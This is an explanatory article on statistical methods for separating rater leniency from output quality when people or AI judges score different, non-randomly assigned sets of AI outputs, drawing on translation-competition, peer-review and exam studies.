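# Correcting for Rater Leniency When Raters Judge Different, Non-Random Sets of AI Outputs

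## Why a rater's average mixes leniency with the quality of what they saw

Much of what people know about the quality of AI systems comes from ratings. A rater, either a person or another AI model (an "AI judge"), reads a summary, a translation or an answer and scores it, say from 1 to 10. Developers use the scores to compare models and to decide what to release. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, list further uses in training: data for fine-tuning, preference data for reinforcement learning, and examples for training AI judges.

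Some raters are more generous than others, and one may give an 8 where another would give a 6. If every rater scored every output, this would hardly affect the ranking of the outputs, because the same raters would score each one. Usually there are far too many outputs for that, so each rater scores only some of them. A rater's high average can then come from generosity or from good outputs, and the averages alone don't show which.

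The problem of separating leniency from quality is much older than AI. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) credits this use of the word "lenient" to a 1929 paper, and asks whether high marks from everyone mean "blatant leniency" or an exceptional person. *Two cultures* (Kenna, 2020) describes a competition for research money at Coventry University, with 44 bids and 11 assessors, where it was impractical for everyone to read everything. One assessor's average mark was about half another's. Kenna objects to shifting the marks until the two averages match, because the first assessor may have drawn the poor bids and the second the good ones.

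### The additive model

A rater's *slice* is the set of outputs that the rater scored. A rater's *leniency* is how far the rater scores above the common standard for the same output. *Severity* is leniency with the sign reversed, so a leniency of −1 is a severity of 1. The common standard can be the scores that other raters give, or a set of benchmark scores, usually ones that a group of experts has agreed on. Eckes (2017) describes both options in *Rater effects*.

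The simplest model of a score adds three things together:

$$y_{ij} = q_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives to output $i$, $q_i$ is the output's quality, $b_j$ is the rater's leniency, and $e_{ij}$ is noise that raises or lowers individual scores but averages out to zero in the long run. A rater with a leniency of 1 gives an output of quality 6 a score of 7, plus or minus the noise. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) uses this equation for assessment panels and traces it to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who developed the approach for trials of crop treatments.

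The model gives each rater a single number $b_j$, the same for good outputs and bad ones and on every topic. (For some AI judges that is false, which matters further on.)

Now average the scores over a rater's slice $S_j$, which holds $n_j$ outputs:

$$\bar{y}_j = b_j + \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in S_j} q_i + \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in S_j} e_{ij}$$

A rater's average is the sum of their leniency, the mean quality of their slice, and the averaged noise. If the noise terms are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged noise has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n_j}$, which is 0.15 when $\sigma = 1.5$ and the slice has 100 outputs. As the slice grows, the noise shrinks and the average gets closer to the sum of leniency and mean quality, two unknowns that can't be separated using the average alone.

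### Two raters, two stories

Suppose raters A and B each score 100 outputs, with none in common, and A's scores average 7 while B's average 5. Noise aside, the two sets could be equally good and A more lenient, or the raters could be equally lenient and A's outputs better.

| Story | A's leniency | Mean quality of A's slice | B's leniency | Mean quality of B's slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal raters, equal slices | +1 | 6 | −1 | 6 |
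| Equal raters, unequal slices | 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Both unequal, in opposite directions | −1 | 8 | +1 | 4 |

Every row gives averages of 7 and 5, but in the bottom row the rater with the *lower* average is the more lenient of the two. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021), a study of the annual machine translation competition, works through the same case with two annotators who scored entirely different sentences. It notes that "without additional information" one cannot conclude that the annotator with the higher mean is more lenient.

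Under the additive model, the individual scores are no better than the averages at separating A's leniency from the quality of the outputs A rated. If we lower A's leniency by some amount $c$ and raise the quality of every output in A's slice by the same $c$, every predicted score stays the same, so both sets of estimates fit the data equally well. MacKay and colleagues prove the general version: whenever the raters and outputs fall into groups with no link between them, we can shift qualities against leniencies in each group independently without changing the fit. Applying the same shift to every group only moves the zero point, which a convention such as "leniencies sum to zero" fixes. That convention doesn't rule out shifting A's group relative to B's, which changes how the quality of their outputs compares.

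More ratings of the same kind don't help either. If A and B each score another thousand outputs from the same sources, their averages settle at 7.00 and 5.00, and the two-point gap is as ambiguous as before. Having each rater score the same outputs again also doesn't help. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI judges scored student essays at least three times each. Nine reached the study's threshold for self-consistency with a single call, and the other three needed two. But a judge's repeated scores converge on its own standard, and Sunkavalli found that the repeats made the scores steadier but no more accurate.

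Someone may have good reason to favour one explanation, for example if A is well known to be lenient, but the conclusion then rests on that outside information and not on the scores. People often choose an explanation without noticing. Subtracting each rater's average (or z-scoring, which also divides by the rater's spread) removes the whole gap, which assumes that the slices were equally good. Leaving the raw averages alone assumes instead that the raters were equally generous, and keeps the whole gap. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2021) points to an assumption of this sort in earlier research on medical exams where each group of examiners sees different students. Those studies estimated the examiners' effect by assuming that average student ability was similar at every site.

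A later exam at the same medical school, Keele in England, shows how far raw averages can mislead. Eight groups of examiners assessed 126 students, and no student met more than one group. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, then asked all the examiners to score a common set of filmed performances so that the groups could be compared. By raw average, group 5 looked the harshest (74.9%) and group 2 the most generous (79.2%). Once the film scores were used to link the groups, group 3 was the harshest. The estimated marks for a student of the same ability ranged from 75.1% to 82.0%, a gap in leniency of 6.9 points, compared with 4.3 points between the raw averages. These estimates are rough because examiners used fewer than half of their chances to score a film.

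### Other things raters do

Leniency is one of several rater effects. Myford and Wolfe (2003) cover five in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*: leniency or severity, central tendency, randomness, halo, and differential leniency. A rater with central tendency keeps to the middle of the scale. Halo occurs when a general impression affects judgements that should be separate, so that a fluent summary also gets a high mark for accuracy. Differential leniency varies with the kind or quality of the output. Another effect is drift, which Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, describe as change in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria.

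Most rater effects leave some trace in the pattern of scores. Central tendency narrows their spread, and halo makes sub-scores rise and fall together. These traces are ambiguous, since a narrow spread may also come from a set of outputs of similar quality. But constant leniency changes only the overall level of the scores. It raises every score by the same amount, as would an equal improvement in every output, so it is the rater effect people most easily mistake for quality.

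This mistake has been standard practice. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from the late 1970s and found that the most popular measure of leniency was the distance between the average rating and the midpoint of the scale. This measure works only if average performance belongs at the midpoint, but, as they point out, employers select and train workers to perform better than that. AI developers similarly try to raise their models' average performance.

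### What leniency disturbs, and what it leaves alone

Take two outputs, 1 and 2, that the same rater $j$ scored. The difference between their scores is

$$y_{1j} - y_{2j} = (q_1 - q_2) + (e_{1j} - e_{2j})$$

and the leniency has cancelled. However harsh the rater, a constant leniency cannot disturb a comparison within one slice. If instead A scored output 1 and B scored output 2, the difference is

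$$y_{1A} - y_{2B} = (q_1 - q_2) + (b_A - b_B) + (e_{1A} - e_{2B})$$

and the gap in leniency goes straight into the comparison.

The cancellation works only if a judge's leniency is constant. Sunkavalli checked this on four sets of English essays. On two sets, all eleven judges tested were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. Another set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. If a judge is harsher on stronger work, the score gaps within its slice are too small. If leniency depends on the topic or on which model wrote the output, even the ranking within a slice can be wrong.

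Rater leniency can distort a ranking of models unless each rater scores the same share of every model's outputs. Suppose models M and N are equally good, with a mean quality of 6 and 100 outputs each. Rater A, with a leniency of +1, scores 80 outputs from M and 20 from N. Rater B, with a leniency of −1, scores the rest. M averages 6.6 and N averages 5.4, though A gives both models a 7 on average and B gives both a 5. Had each rater scored 50 outputs from each model, both averages would be 6. In 2018, the organisers of the translation competition that Knowles studied put the same proportion of every system's translations into each batch of 100, so that a harsh judge would lower all systems' scores alike.

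*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) lists product launches among the decisions that need a stable ranking of systems. It is less clear how often leniency changes a real ranking of AI models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed OpenAI's data on news summaries, in which 15 raters scored the work of 19 sources, mostly language models. A model called T5 came top on raw scores, but two models trained on human feedback overtook it after an adjustment for severity and central tendency. However, most raters had scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on, which should already have cancelled much of the constant leniency. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also ran the adjustment separately for each source because they could not estimate a joint version. They call the result a proof of concept, which is the safest way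 to read it.

**Pass marks** are more sensitive to leniency because a threshold compares each output with a fixed number, so leniency matters even when there is only one rater and nothing to rank. Sunkavalli's judges all scored the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Relative to the human scores, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points higher and the most severe 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed by the human scores but failed by those of one severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite. The usual check, correlation with the human scores, would not have caught this, because adding a constant to all of a judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. Every judge's correlation lay between .47 and .56.

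People differ less than that, at least after training. On the English essays, the two trained raters of each set differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the AI judges had a spread of 15–33%. Training doesn't always make raters equally lenient, though. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had professional raters mark translation errors, each with a similar workload from every system, and their average scores still differed from the mean by up to about 20% for English to German and 30% for Chinese to English. A given gap between raters changes more verdicts when more cases lie near the cutoff. In the earlier Keele exam, adjusting for the examiners changed the result for 1 to 18 of 113 students, depending on where Yeates and colleagues placed the pass mark. In the later exam, it changed one result.

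Trends have the same weakness, because a change in the average score between two dates can come from the rater or from the work. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, start from the concern that scoring becomes more lenient or more strict between one occasion and the next. With an AI judge, this can happen as soon as the model is replaced. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the scores for the same essays fell by 133 points. If a school made that switch between two year groups, its scores would drop sharply even if the students wrote equally well. Because the two groups would have written different essays, the school couldn't tell from the scores alone that the change of judge had caused the drop.

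A model trained on raters' labels also learns the raters' standards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) divides annotators by how consistently they judge harm. The more consistent half rated content 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and dropping the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Although the filter selected only for consistency, it also changed how severe the labels were overall. It is still unknown whether reward models trained on the filtered labels are better.

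In each of these cases, someone has a 7 from one rater and a 5 from another and needs to know how much of the gap comes from differences between the raters. Scores from two separate sets of outputs aren't enough to determine this. The further information needed might be a record of how the outputs reached each rater, some outputs that both raters scored, or reference scores that people have reason to trust.

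## Normalizing by each rater's mean and spread: when it helps and when it harms

Scores often come without that further information. Analysts then usually compare each score with the same rater's other scores. This is called *per-rater normalization*, and it has two common forms.

*Centring* subtracts a rater's average from each of that rater's scores. Adding the average over all raters then returns the scores to the original scale. *Z-scoring* divides each centred score by the rater's standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the rater's scores spread. Each rater's z-scores then have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.

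Suppose A and B each score three outputs:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 5, 8 |
| Centred | −1, 0, 1 | −3, 0, 3 |
| Z-scored | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

The raters' favourite outputs tie on raw scores. After centring, B's favourite is two points ahead, and after z-scoring they tie again. Which result is right depends on how the raters differ and how the sets of outputs they judged differ, and six numbers are too few to determine that.

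### What centring removes and what it puts in

Take the additive model again, and write $m_j$ for the mean quality of rater $j$'s slice and $\bar{e}_j$ for the averaged noise. Then

$$y_{ij} - \bar{y}_j = q_i + e_{ij} - (m_j + \bar{e}_j)$$

Centring removes the leniency $b_j$ completely, which is its appeal. But it also subtracts the mean quality of the rater's slice, so an output scores lower when the other outputs in its slice are better. Comparisons within a slice don't change, because centring subtracts the same amount from every score there. In comparisons across raters, the error from leniency is replaced by an error from the slice mean. Centring therefore makes these comparisons more accurate only when slice means vary less from rater to rater than leniency does.

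Slice means vary for two reasons. One is non-random assignment: a rater gets the medical questions, say, or mostly outputs from the newest model. The other is luck, since even a random draw of outputs is sometimes a good one. If $\tau^2$ is the variance that comes from the assignment, $\sigma_q^2$ the variance of quality among outputs, $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the noise, and $n$ the number of outputs per rater, then

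$$\text{variance of slice means} \approx \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n}$$

and centring helps when this is smaller than the variance of leniency, $\sigma_b^2$. If quality and noise both have an SD of 1, luck gives the slice means an SD of 0.14 with 100 outputs per rater, and 0.82 with three. More outputs shrink the luck but do nothing to $\tau^2$. A rater who always gets the easy topic will have a strong slice however long they work.

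The same thing happens over time. If a team subtracts each month's average from that month's scores, every month's average becomes zero, so the team can't use those averages to tell whether its model has improved.

### Subtracting only part of the average

Centring and leaving the scores alone are the two ends of a range. In between, we can subtract a fraction $\lambda$ of the rater's deviation from the overall mean $\bar{y}$:

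$$y_{ij} - \lambda(\bar{y}_j - \bar{y})$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the raw score, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the centred one. The error left over for rater $j$ is $b_j - \lambda(\bar{y}_j - \bar{y})$, counting leniency from the average rater. Its variance is

$$\text{var}(b) - 2\lambda\,\text{cov}(b, \bar{y}_j) + \lambda^2\,\text{var}(\bar{y}_j)$$

which is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{cov}(\text{leniency}, \text{rater mean})}{\text{var}(\text{rater mean})}$$

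This is the slope when we predict leniency from the rater's average. The more a high average reflects leniency rather than good outputs, the more of it we should remove.

Suppose leniency has an SD of 0.5, luck is negligible, and a rater's leniency is unrelated to the quality of their slice. The covariance is then the variance of leniency, 0.25. If the slice means have an SD of 0.2, the best fraction is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. If their SD is 0.8, the best fraction falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.64), or 0.28.

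| Error left per rater (SD) | Slice means with SD 0.2 | Slice means with SD 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full centring | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Best fraction | 0.19 | 0.42 |

When slices are similar, full centring is nearly as good as the best fraction. When slices are very different, full centring is much worse than doing nothing, and even the best fraction doesn't help much.

To use the formula, though, we have to know how much of the variation between raters is leniency, and we can't learn that from separate slices. If we swap the two numbers in the last column, so that leniency has an SD of 0.8 and slice quality an SD of 0.5, the raters' averages spread just as widely as before, but the best fraction becomes 0.72.

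When leniency is correlated with slice quality, the best fraction to remove can fall below 0 or above 1. If more lenient raters tend to get weaker outputs, with a correlation of −0.7, the best fraction is −0.09 in the case with slice SD 0.8, so a high average is, if anything, a faint sign of severity. In the case with slice SD 0.2, it is 1.2, so even full centring removes too little. The later Keele exam may be a real example. Its examiner groups differed more in estimated leniency than in raw averages, as would happen if the more lenient groups had met weaker students.

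Random assignment makes the problem much easier. There is then no $\tau^2$ and no link, and the spread of scores within each rater's slice shows how much the averages should differ by luck. Say the scores within a slice have a variance of 2 and each rater scored 10 outputs. Luck alone gives the averages a variance of 0.2. If their actual variance is 0.45, the remaining 0.25 is leniency, and the best fraction is 0.25/0.45, or 0.56. (The hierarchical models covered later build this kind of shrinkage into a full model of raters and outputs.)

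### When each rater scores only a few outputs

With small slices, centring can do harm even if the assignment is perfectly random. A rater's average includes the very output we are trying to judge, so it helps to separate that output from the others. With $n$ outputs in the slice, the centred score equals

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\left[(q_i + e_{ij}) - \text{average of } (q + e) \text{ over the other } n-1 \text{ outputs}\right]$$

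The factor in front is the same for every rater with $n$ outputs, so it can't affect a ranking among them. Centring replaces the rater's leniency with the average quality plus noise of the other $n-1$ outputs, which has variance $(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2)/(n-1)$. For three outputs per rater, centring improves the ranking only if the variance of leniency is more than half the variance of quality and noise together. If quality and noise each have an SD of 1, leniency would also need an SD above 1, which means raters would have to differ in leniency more than outputs differ in quality.

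With a leniency SD of 0.5, the break-even point is nine outputs per rater. The table gives the chance of putting two outputs from different raters in the right order, assuming random assignment and normal distributions. If all raters were equally lenient, the chance would be only 75.0% because single scores are noisy.

| Outputs per rater | Raw | Centred | Best fraction of the average removed |
|---|---|---|---|
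| 3 | 73.2% | 69.6% | 73.6% (fraction 0.27) |
| 10 | 73.2% | 73.4% | 74.1% (fraction 0.56) |
| 100 | 73.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% (fraction 0.93) |

When each rater judges three outputs, leniency causes a loss of 1.8 percentage points and centring adds a further loss of 3.6. Subtracting only the best fraction of each rater's mean recovers very little, because three scores are too few to estimate a rater's leniency well. With one output per rater, every centred score is zero.

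Academic peer reviewers normally judge sets this small. Ding, Kamath and colleagues (*Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*, 2022) put the typical load at one to six papers per reviewer, and note that conference organisers who tried to adjust for differences between reviewers have been unhappy with the results. They quote John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried such an adjustment and "generally found it significantly harmful".

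### What dividing by the spread adds

Some raters use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. To allow for this, give each rater a slope $a_j$ as well as a leniency:

$$y_{ij} = a_j q_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

A rater with a slope of 2 turns a one-point difference in quality into a two-point difference in score, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 turns it into half a point. Centring does not remove these differences. If several raters score each output and their scores are averaged, raters with steeper slopes have more influence on the average. Dividing by each rater's SD evens out their influence.

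Z-scoring carries a similar risk to centring, because the spread of a rater's scores also depends on the slice of outputs they judge. Suppose two raters both have a slope of 1 and a noise SD of 0.5. One scores a uniform set of outputs, whose quality has an SD of 0.3, and the other scores a mixed set with an SD of 2. Their scores have SDs of about 0.58 and 2.06. Z-scoring would turn the same one-point difference in quality into 1.7 units for the first rater and 0.5 for the second. It would also multiply the first rater's noise by 1.7.

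Small slices also make this worse, because the SD of three scores is typically off by about half its true value, compared with 7% for a hundred scores. With two scores, z-scoring keeps only their order, so the better output gets the same z-score whether it was ahead by one point or five. A rater who gives every output the same score has an SD of zero, which makes the division impossible. Knowles reports that the organisers of the WMT translation competition dropped such raters.

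Z-scores also have no units, so a pass mark of 6 out of 10 can't be applied to them. Converting them back to the original scale doesn't make the pass mark meaningful again, because every rater's slice will still have the same average and much the same share of passes, however good its outputs were.

Still, dividing by each rater's spread can help when slopes differ enough. Ding and colleagues simulated a conference with 100 papers and 100 reviewers, randomly assigning three papers to each reviewer and three reviewers to each paper. True quality had a variance of 1 and the reviewers' leniency a variance of 0.5. Slopes came from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so about 10% of reviewers had a slope below 0.11 and about 5% had a slope above 3. The researchers ranked the papers by average raw score and by average z-score, then counted the pairs of papers in the wrong order. Z-scoring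 reduced this count significantly, even with three scores per reviewer.

This result is consistent with the previous section's arithmetic. If all slopes were equal to 1, the simulated leniency would be exactly at the break-even point for centring, and any noise would make centring harmful. Ding and colleagues didn't test centring alone, but its effect can be calculated from their settings. With no noise, the correlation between a paper's average score and its true quality is 0.82 for raw scores, 0.77 after centring, and about 0.87 after z-scoring. So all of the gain comes from dividing by each reviewer's spread, and it depends on reviewers differing in slope far more than the additive model allows.

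A third method in the simulation used the reviewers' true slopes and leniencies, as if the organisers knew them from earlier conferences. Its error was several times smaller still.

### The translation rankings

In 2017 WMT made scores from 0 to 100 its main format for human ratings, began z-scoring them, and based its official ranking on the average z-scores. At the time, annotators scored single sentences in the mixed batches of 100 described earlier. In 2019 WMT kept the z-scoring but began showing annotators whole documents, because context matters in translation. Software pooled the documents from all systems and drew from the pool to fill batches of up to 70 sentences.

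Knowles explains the problem with a batch of four sentences that score 25, 50, 50 and 75. A sentence with a score of 50 gets a z-score of 0. Now replace the other 50 with a 0, perhaps a deliberately damaged translation that the organisers slipped in as a quality check. The remaining 50 rises to 0.39. Replace it with a 100 instead, perhaps a good human translation, and the 50 falls to −0.39. The sentence and its raw score are the same each time. (WMT included the quality checks when it calculated each annotator's mean and SD, and then left them out of the system averages.)

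To see whether this affected real rankings, Knowles deleted one system's scores from the 2018–2020 data, recalculated the z-scores, and ranked the rest again. If z-scoring removed only differences between raters, the order of the other systems would stay the same. She tested 21 rankings from sentence-sampled batches and 25 from document batches, each for one language pair in one year.

| Scores removed | Order changed: sentence-sampled | Order changed: document-batched | Significance groups changed: sentence-sampled | Significance groups changed: document-batched |
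|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Worst system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |

WMT puts systems into separate significance groups when a statistical test finds a difference between them. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping ranks.

Deleting scores also leaves less data, which could on its own make a ranking less stable. So Knowles ran a second version that kept the human translations but divided their raw scores by numbers from 1.25 to 10. Again the document-batched rankings changed more often. In the 2020 English–German ranking, the systems AFRL and PROMT_NMT started in the same significance group. Their own raw scores stayed the same, but as the human scores fell, AFRL moved significantly ahead, then PROMT_NMT did, and then they shared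 a group again with PROMT_NMT on top.

The cause is an uneven mix of systems within batches. Ten or more systems often took part, and many documents were longer than ten sentences, so a batch of 100 sentences could not fit a document from each system. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian data, one system appeared in 51 batches but shared only 23 to 31 of them with any given competitor. A system that often shared batches with strong competitors received lower scores after normalization as a result.

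Centring scores on each rater's mean can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose two raters are equally lenient. One scores system P, with quality 6.1, and an excellent system with quality 8. The other scores system Q, with quality 6.0, and a poor system with quality 4. If each rater sees equal numbers of outputs from their two systems, centring gives P −0.95 and Q +1.0.

The draw was random, so in principle each batch had the same expected quality. The effect of luck on a batch depends on how many independent draws it contains. If seventy sentences are drawn one at a time, the $n$ in the formula for luck is close to seventy. If they come in documents of ten, $n$ is closer to seven than to seventy, because all the sentences in one document translation share a system and a topic. The platform that WMT used for translations out of English made this problem worse by treating each batch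 as a separate annotator, so it never averaged one person's scores across batches.

Knowles's test shows that z-scoring introduced an error that depended on which other systems the same raters judged, but it doesn't show that this error was larger than the one z-scoring removed. Raw averages would pass the test perfectly, because deleting one system doesn't change another's raw average, but leniency can badly distort them.

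Uneven batches also distort raw averages, because some documents are harder to translate. In *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Lo and Knowles (2023) replaced human raters with automatic metrics, which apply the same standard to every sentence. They compared the ranking of systems on the sentences that WMT had sampled with the ranking on the full test set. Where WMT had sampled whole documents separately for each system, the two rankings differed in 34 of 43 cases under the YiSi-1 metric. When the same passages were sampled for every system, they differed in 18 of 43 cases in the median simulation. This alternative also spread its passages over more documents, so matching explains only part of the improvement.

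### Why careful grouping leaves less for normalization to do

If uneven sets of outputs cause the harm, a better way of assigning outputs to raters should help more than a better formula. Riley and colleagues at Google tested both. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations from 2022. The translations covered 181 documents, with 15 systems translating into German and 13 into Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a weighting scheme turned the errors into scores. Three raters from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese scored every system's version of each document.

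Because every translation had three ratings, the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by choosing which rater's scores to use for each translation. They measured how often a second study would agree with a first using the *stable ranking probability*, which is the share of all ordered pairs of simulated studies in which the second repeats the direction of every significant difference found in the first. They chose this strict measure because more common ones, such as rank correlation, mostly reflected differences between systems that any study would detect.

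They grouped the translations in three ways:

- In *pseudo-side-by-side* grouping, the same rater scores every system's translation of a given document, one at a time.
- *System-balanced* grouping gives each rater equal numbers from every system, but possibly of different documents.
- With no grouping, chance decides, and a rater may get more from some systems than from others.

Pseudo-side-by-side grouping was far more stable than no grouping, about twice as stable for German. System-balanced grouping was also more stable than no grouping, but usually less stable than pseudo-side-by-side. It protects against a rater who is harsh on everything, but not against one who is harsh on a certain kind of text.

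The researchers also compared four treatments of the scores: none, z-scoring, multiplying each rater's scores so that all raters have the same mean, and a version of that multiplication weighted toward raters who find more errors. Z-scoring gave the most stable results. It helped a lot when there was no grouping or when a few raters did most of the work, and for Chinese, normalization could bring ungrouped studies up to the level of grouped ones. In the design that Riley and colleagues recommend, with pseudo-side-by-side grouping and equal workloads, the gain was usually modest, and for German it was quite small in the larger studies. They recommend z-scoring only weakly because it helps most in studies that don't follow their other advice.

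The gain is modest because subtracting a rater's mean can't change the ranking when that rater scores every system on the same documents. It shifts every system's score by the same amount. Any gain from z-scoring must then come from dividing by the rater's spread, which stops the raters with the widest spread from dominating. In this scoring scheme, those tend to be the harsh raters, who mark more errors and more serious ones.

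Z-scoring helped with ungrouped translations here but caused trouble in WMT's uneven batches, and much of the difference is probably due to the size of the slices. In an ungrouped German study of all 181 documents, each rater would score nearly 390 document translations, and in the smallest simulated studies about 45. Chance evens out the mix of systems much better over 45 draws than over seven. None of the three groupings simulates a project manager who sends one rater the best system's work, so the study offers no evidence that z-scoring is safe in that case.

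The two studies also measured different things. Knowles looked for a specific error, while Riley and colleagues looked for repeatability and warned that reducing the variation in a ranking could bias it away from the true one. A method can be stable because it makes the same mistake every time. Their Chinese data may contain an example. Studies in which a few raters did most of the work were more stable than balanced ones, but nobody knows whether they were more accurate.

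### What translation campaigns do now

By 2025, WMT had stopped using z-scores for its official ranking. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes the protocol used for most language pairs, Error Span Annotation, in which professional annotators mark the errors in a passage and then score it from 0 to 100. A system's human score was the plain average of its passage scores. The organisers used the same source texts for all systems so that they could compare any two systems passage by passage. Every annotator also completed one identical task, an anchor set (covered in a later section). The organisers can use it to study differences between annotators, but they did not adjust the official averages for those differences.

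Google's translation researchers have kept the same kind of grouping. In a newer experiment, reported in *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) assigned raters to each document and kept the same assignment for all systems' translations of it. They cite Knowles as evidence that normalization can be harmful in the wrong setting.

A newer approach puts several translations of the same text on one screen. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten English–Japanese translations of each text, nine by machines and one by a person. Annotators still scored each translation separately, and the researchers ranked systems by simple, uncorrected averages. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average disagreement between two annotators fell from 20 points to 17.

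Neighbouring translations can still affect scores, by influencing the annotator rather than the formula. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation's score dropped by a very small but consistent amount when a stronger one was on the same screen. Overall score levels also depended on the layout. The weakest system averaged 58.0 when translations appeared alone and 68.7 when they appeared in pairs. The ranking of systems changed much less, so the averages are safer for comparing systems within one layout than for comparing scores across layouts or years.

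WMT (2026) announced a contrastive evaluation of this sort for its 2026 competition, using "dynamic sampling" so that people could judge nearly all the submitted systems. *Pearmut* (2026), which describes the annotation tool WMT chose, cites the forthcoming results as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. If dynamic sampling gives some systems more ratings than others, annotators may again see different mixes of systems. Z-scoring their ratings would then reintroduce the error that Knowles found, and plain averages would be fair only if lenient and severe annotators were spread evenly across the systems.

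## Checking how outputs were assigned and whether raters can be compared

*Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) recounts a 1932 study of New Jersey courts in which each judge received convicted defendants at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of them and the most lenient 33.6%. The study also describes an experiment in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers marked the same exam and gave it scores from 28 to 92. Both comparisons measure leniency, but comparing the judges depends on random assignment because they saw different cases, while the teachers can be compared without it because they all marked the same work.

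To correct ratings of AI outputs for rater leniency, analysts need random assignment, outputs rated by more than one rater, or both, and they should check which they have before choosing a method.

### How outputs reached the raters

The check starts with the rule that decided which rater got which output. The written plan is rarely enough, so the analyst also needs queue logs and routing code, which show what happened, including any outputs that raters skipped, chose for themselves or passed to a colleague. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that without careful supervision, some pairs of raters never change partners, even when the plan calls for a change at every session.

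| What decides who gets an output | Example | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Shuffled queue | Centring, if slices are large |
| Recorded features, such as language, topic or source model | Expert routing | Centring after adjusting for those features |
| Quality itself | Escalation of suspect outputs | Only methods that use shared outputs |

A shuffled queue assigns outputs by chance, giving each rater the next output from a randomly ordered list. The raters' sets of outputs then differ in quality only by luck, though these differences are larger when whole batches are shuffled instead of single outputs, as happened with WMT's document batches. Working hours can also make the assignment non-random. If a team loads one model's outputs in the morning and another's in the evening, the evening raters mostly see the second model's outputs. Chyn and colleagues describe the same problem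 in courts, where some judges only take cases at certain times of day.

**Recorded features.** Evaluation teams may send medical answers to doctors and German translations to German speakers. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) describes a similar system at the US patent office, which classifies each application by technology and sends it to a group of specialist examiners called an art unit. Within the unit, assignment is effectively random among the examiners working there at the time. An examiner's grant rate is therefore comparable with the rates of colleagues in the same unit and period, but not with rates elsewhere. The paper uses the term *relative leniency* for an examiner's leniency compared with others who could have handled the same application.

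The same adjustment works for ratings. Suppose medical answers have a mean quality of 5 and travel answers 7. Rater A has a leniency of +0.5 and scores mostly medical answers, while rater B has a leniency of −0.5 and scores mostly travel answers.

| | Medical average | Travel average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5.5 (80 outputs) | 7.5 (20 outputs) | 5.9 |
| Rater B | 4.5 (20 outputs) | 6.5 (80 outputs) | 6.1 |

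B has the higher overall average but is one point harsher on both topics. Ordinary centring would lower B's scores by 0.2 relative to A's and widen the gap within each topic to 1.2 points. Comparing the raters within each topic gives the correct gap of 1 point, which we can then remove from their scores. We should not also subtract the topic averages from the scores, because the travel answers really are better.

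If raters A and B score only medical answers while C and D score only travel answers, we can compare A with B and C with D, but not A with C. The adjustment must cover every feature that the routing rule used, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call the *necessary controls*. Other features that predict quality, such as length, are optional and only make the estimates more precise.

Outputs are sometimes assigned by quality. In an escalation system, a junior rater or a cheap AI judge checks every output and sends the suspect ones to a better-qualified senior rater. The senior rater sees worse outputs on average, so their low average score is not evidence that they are severe. Centring each rater's scores would raise the scores of those bad outputs to the level of everyone else's.

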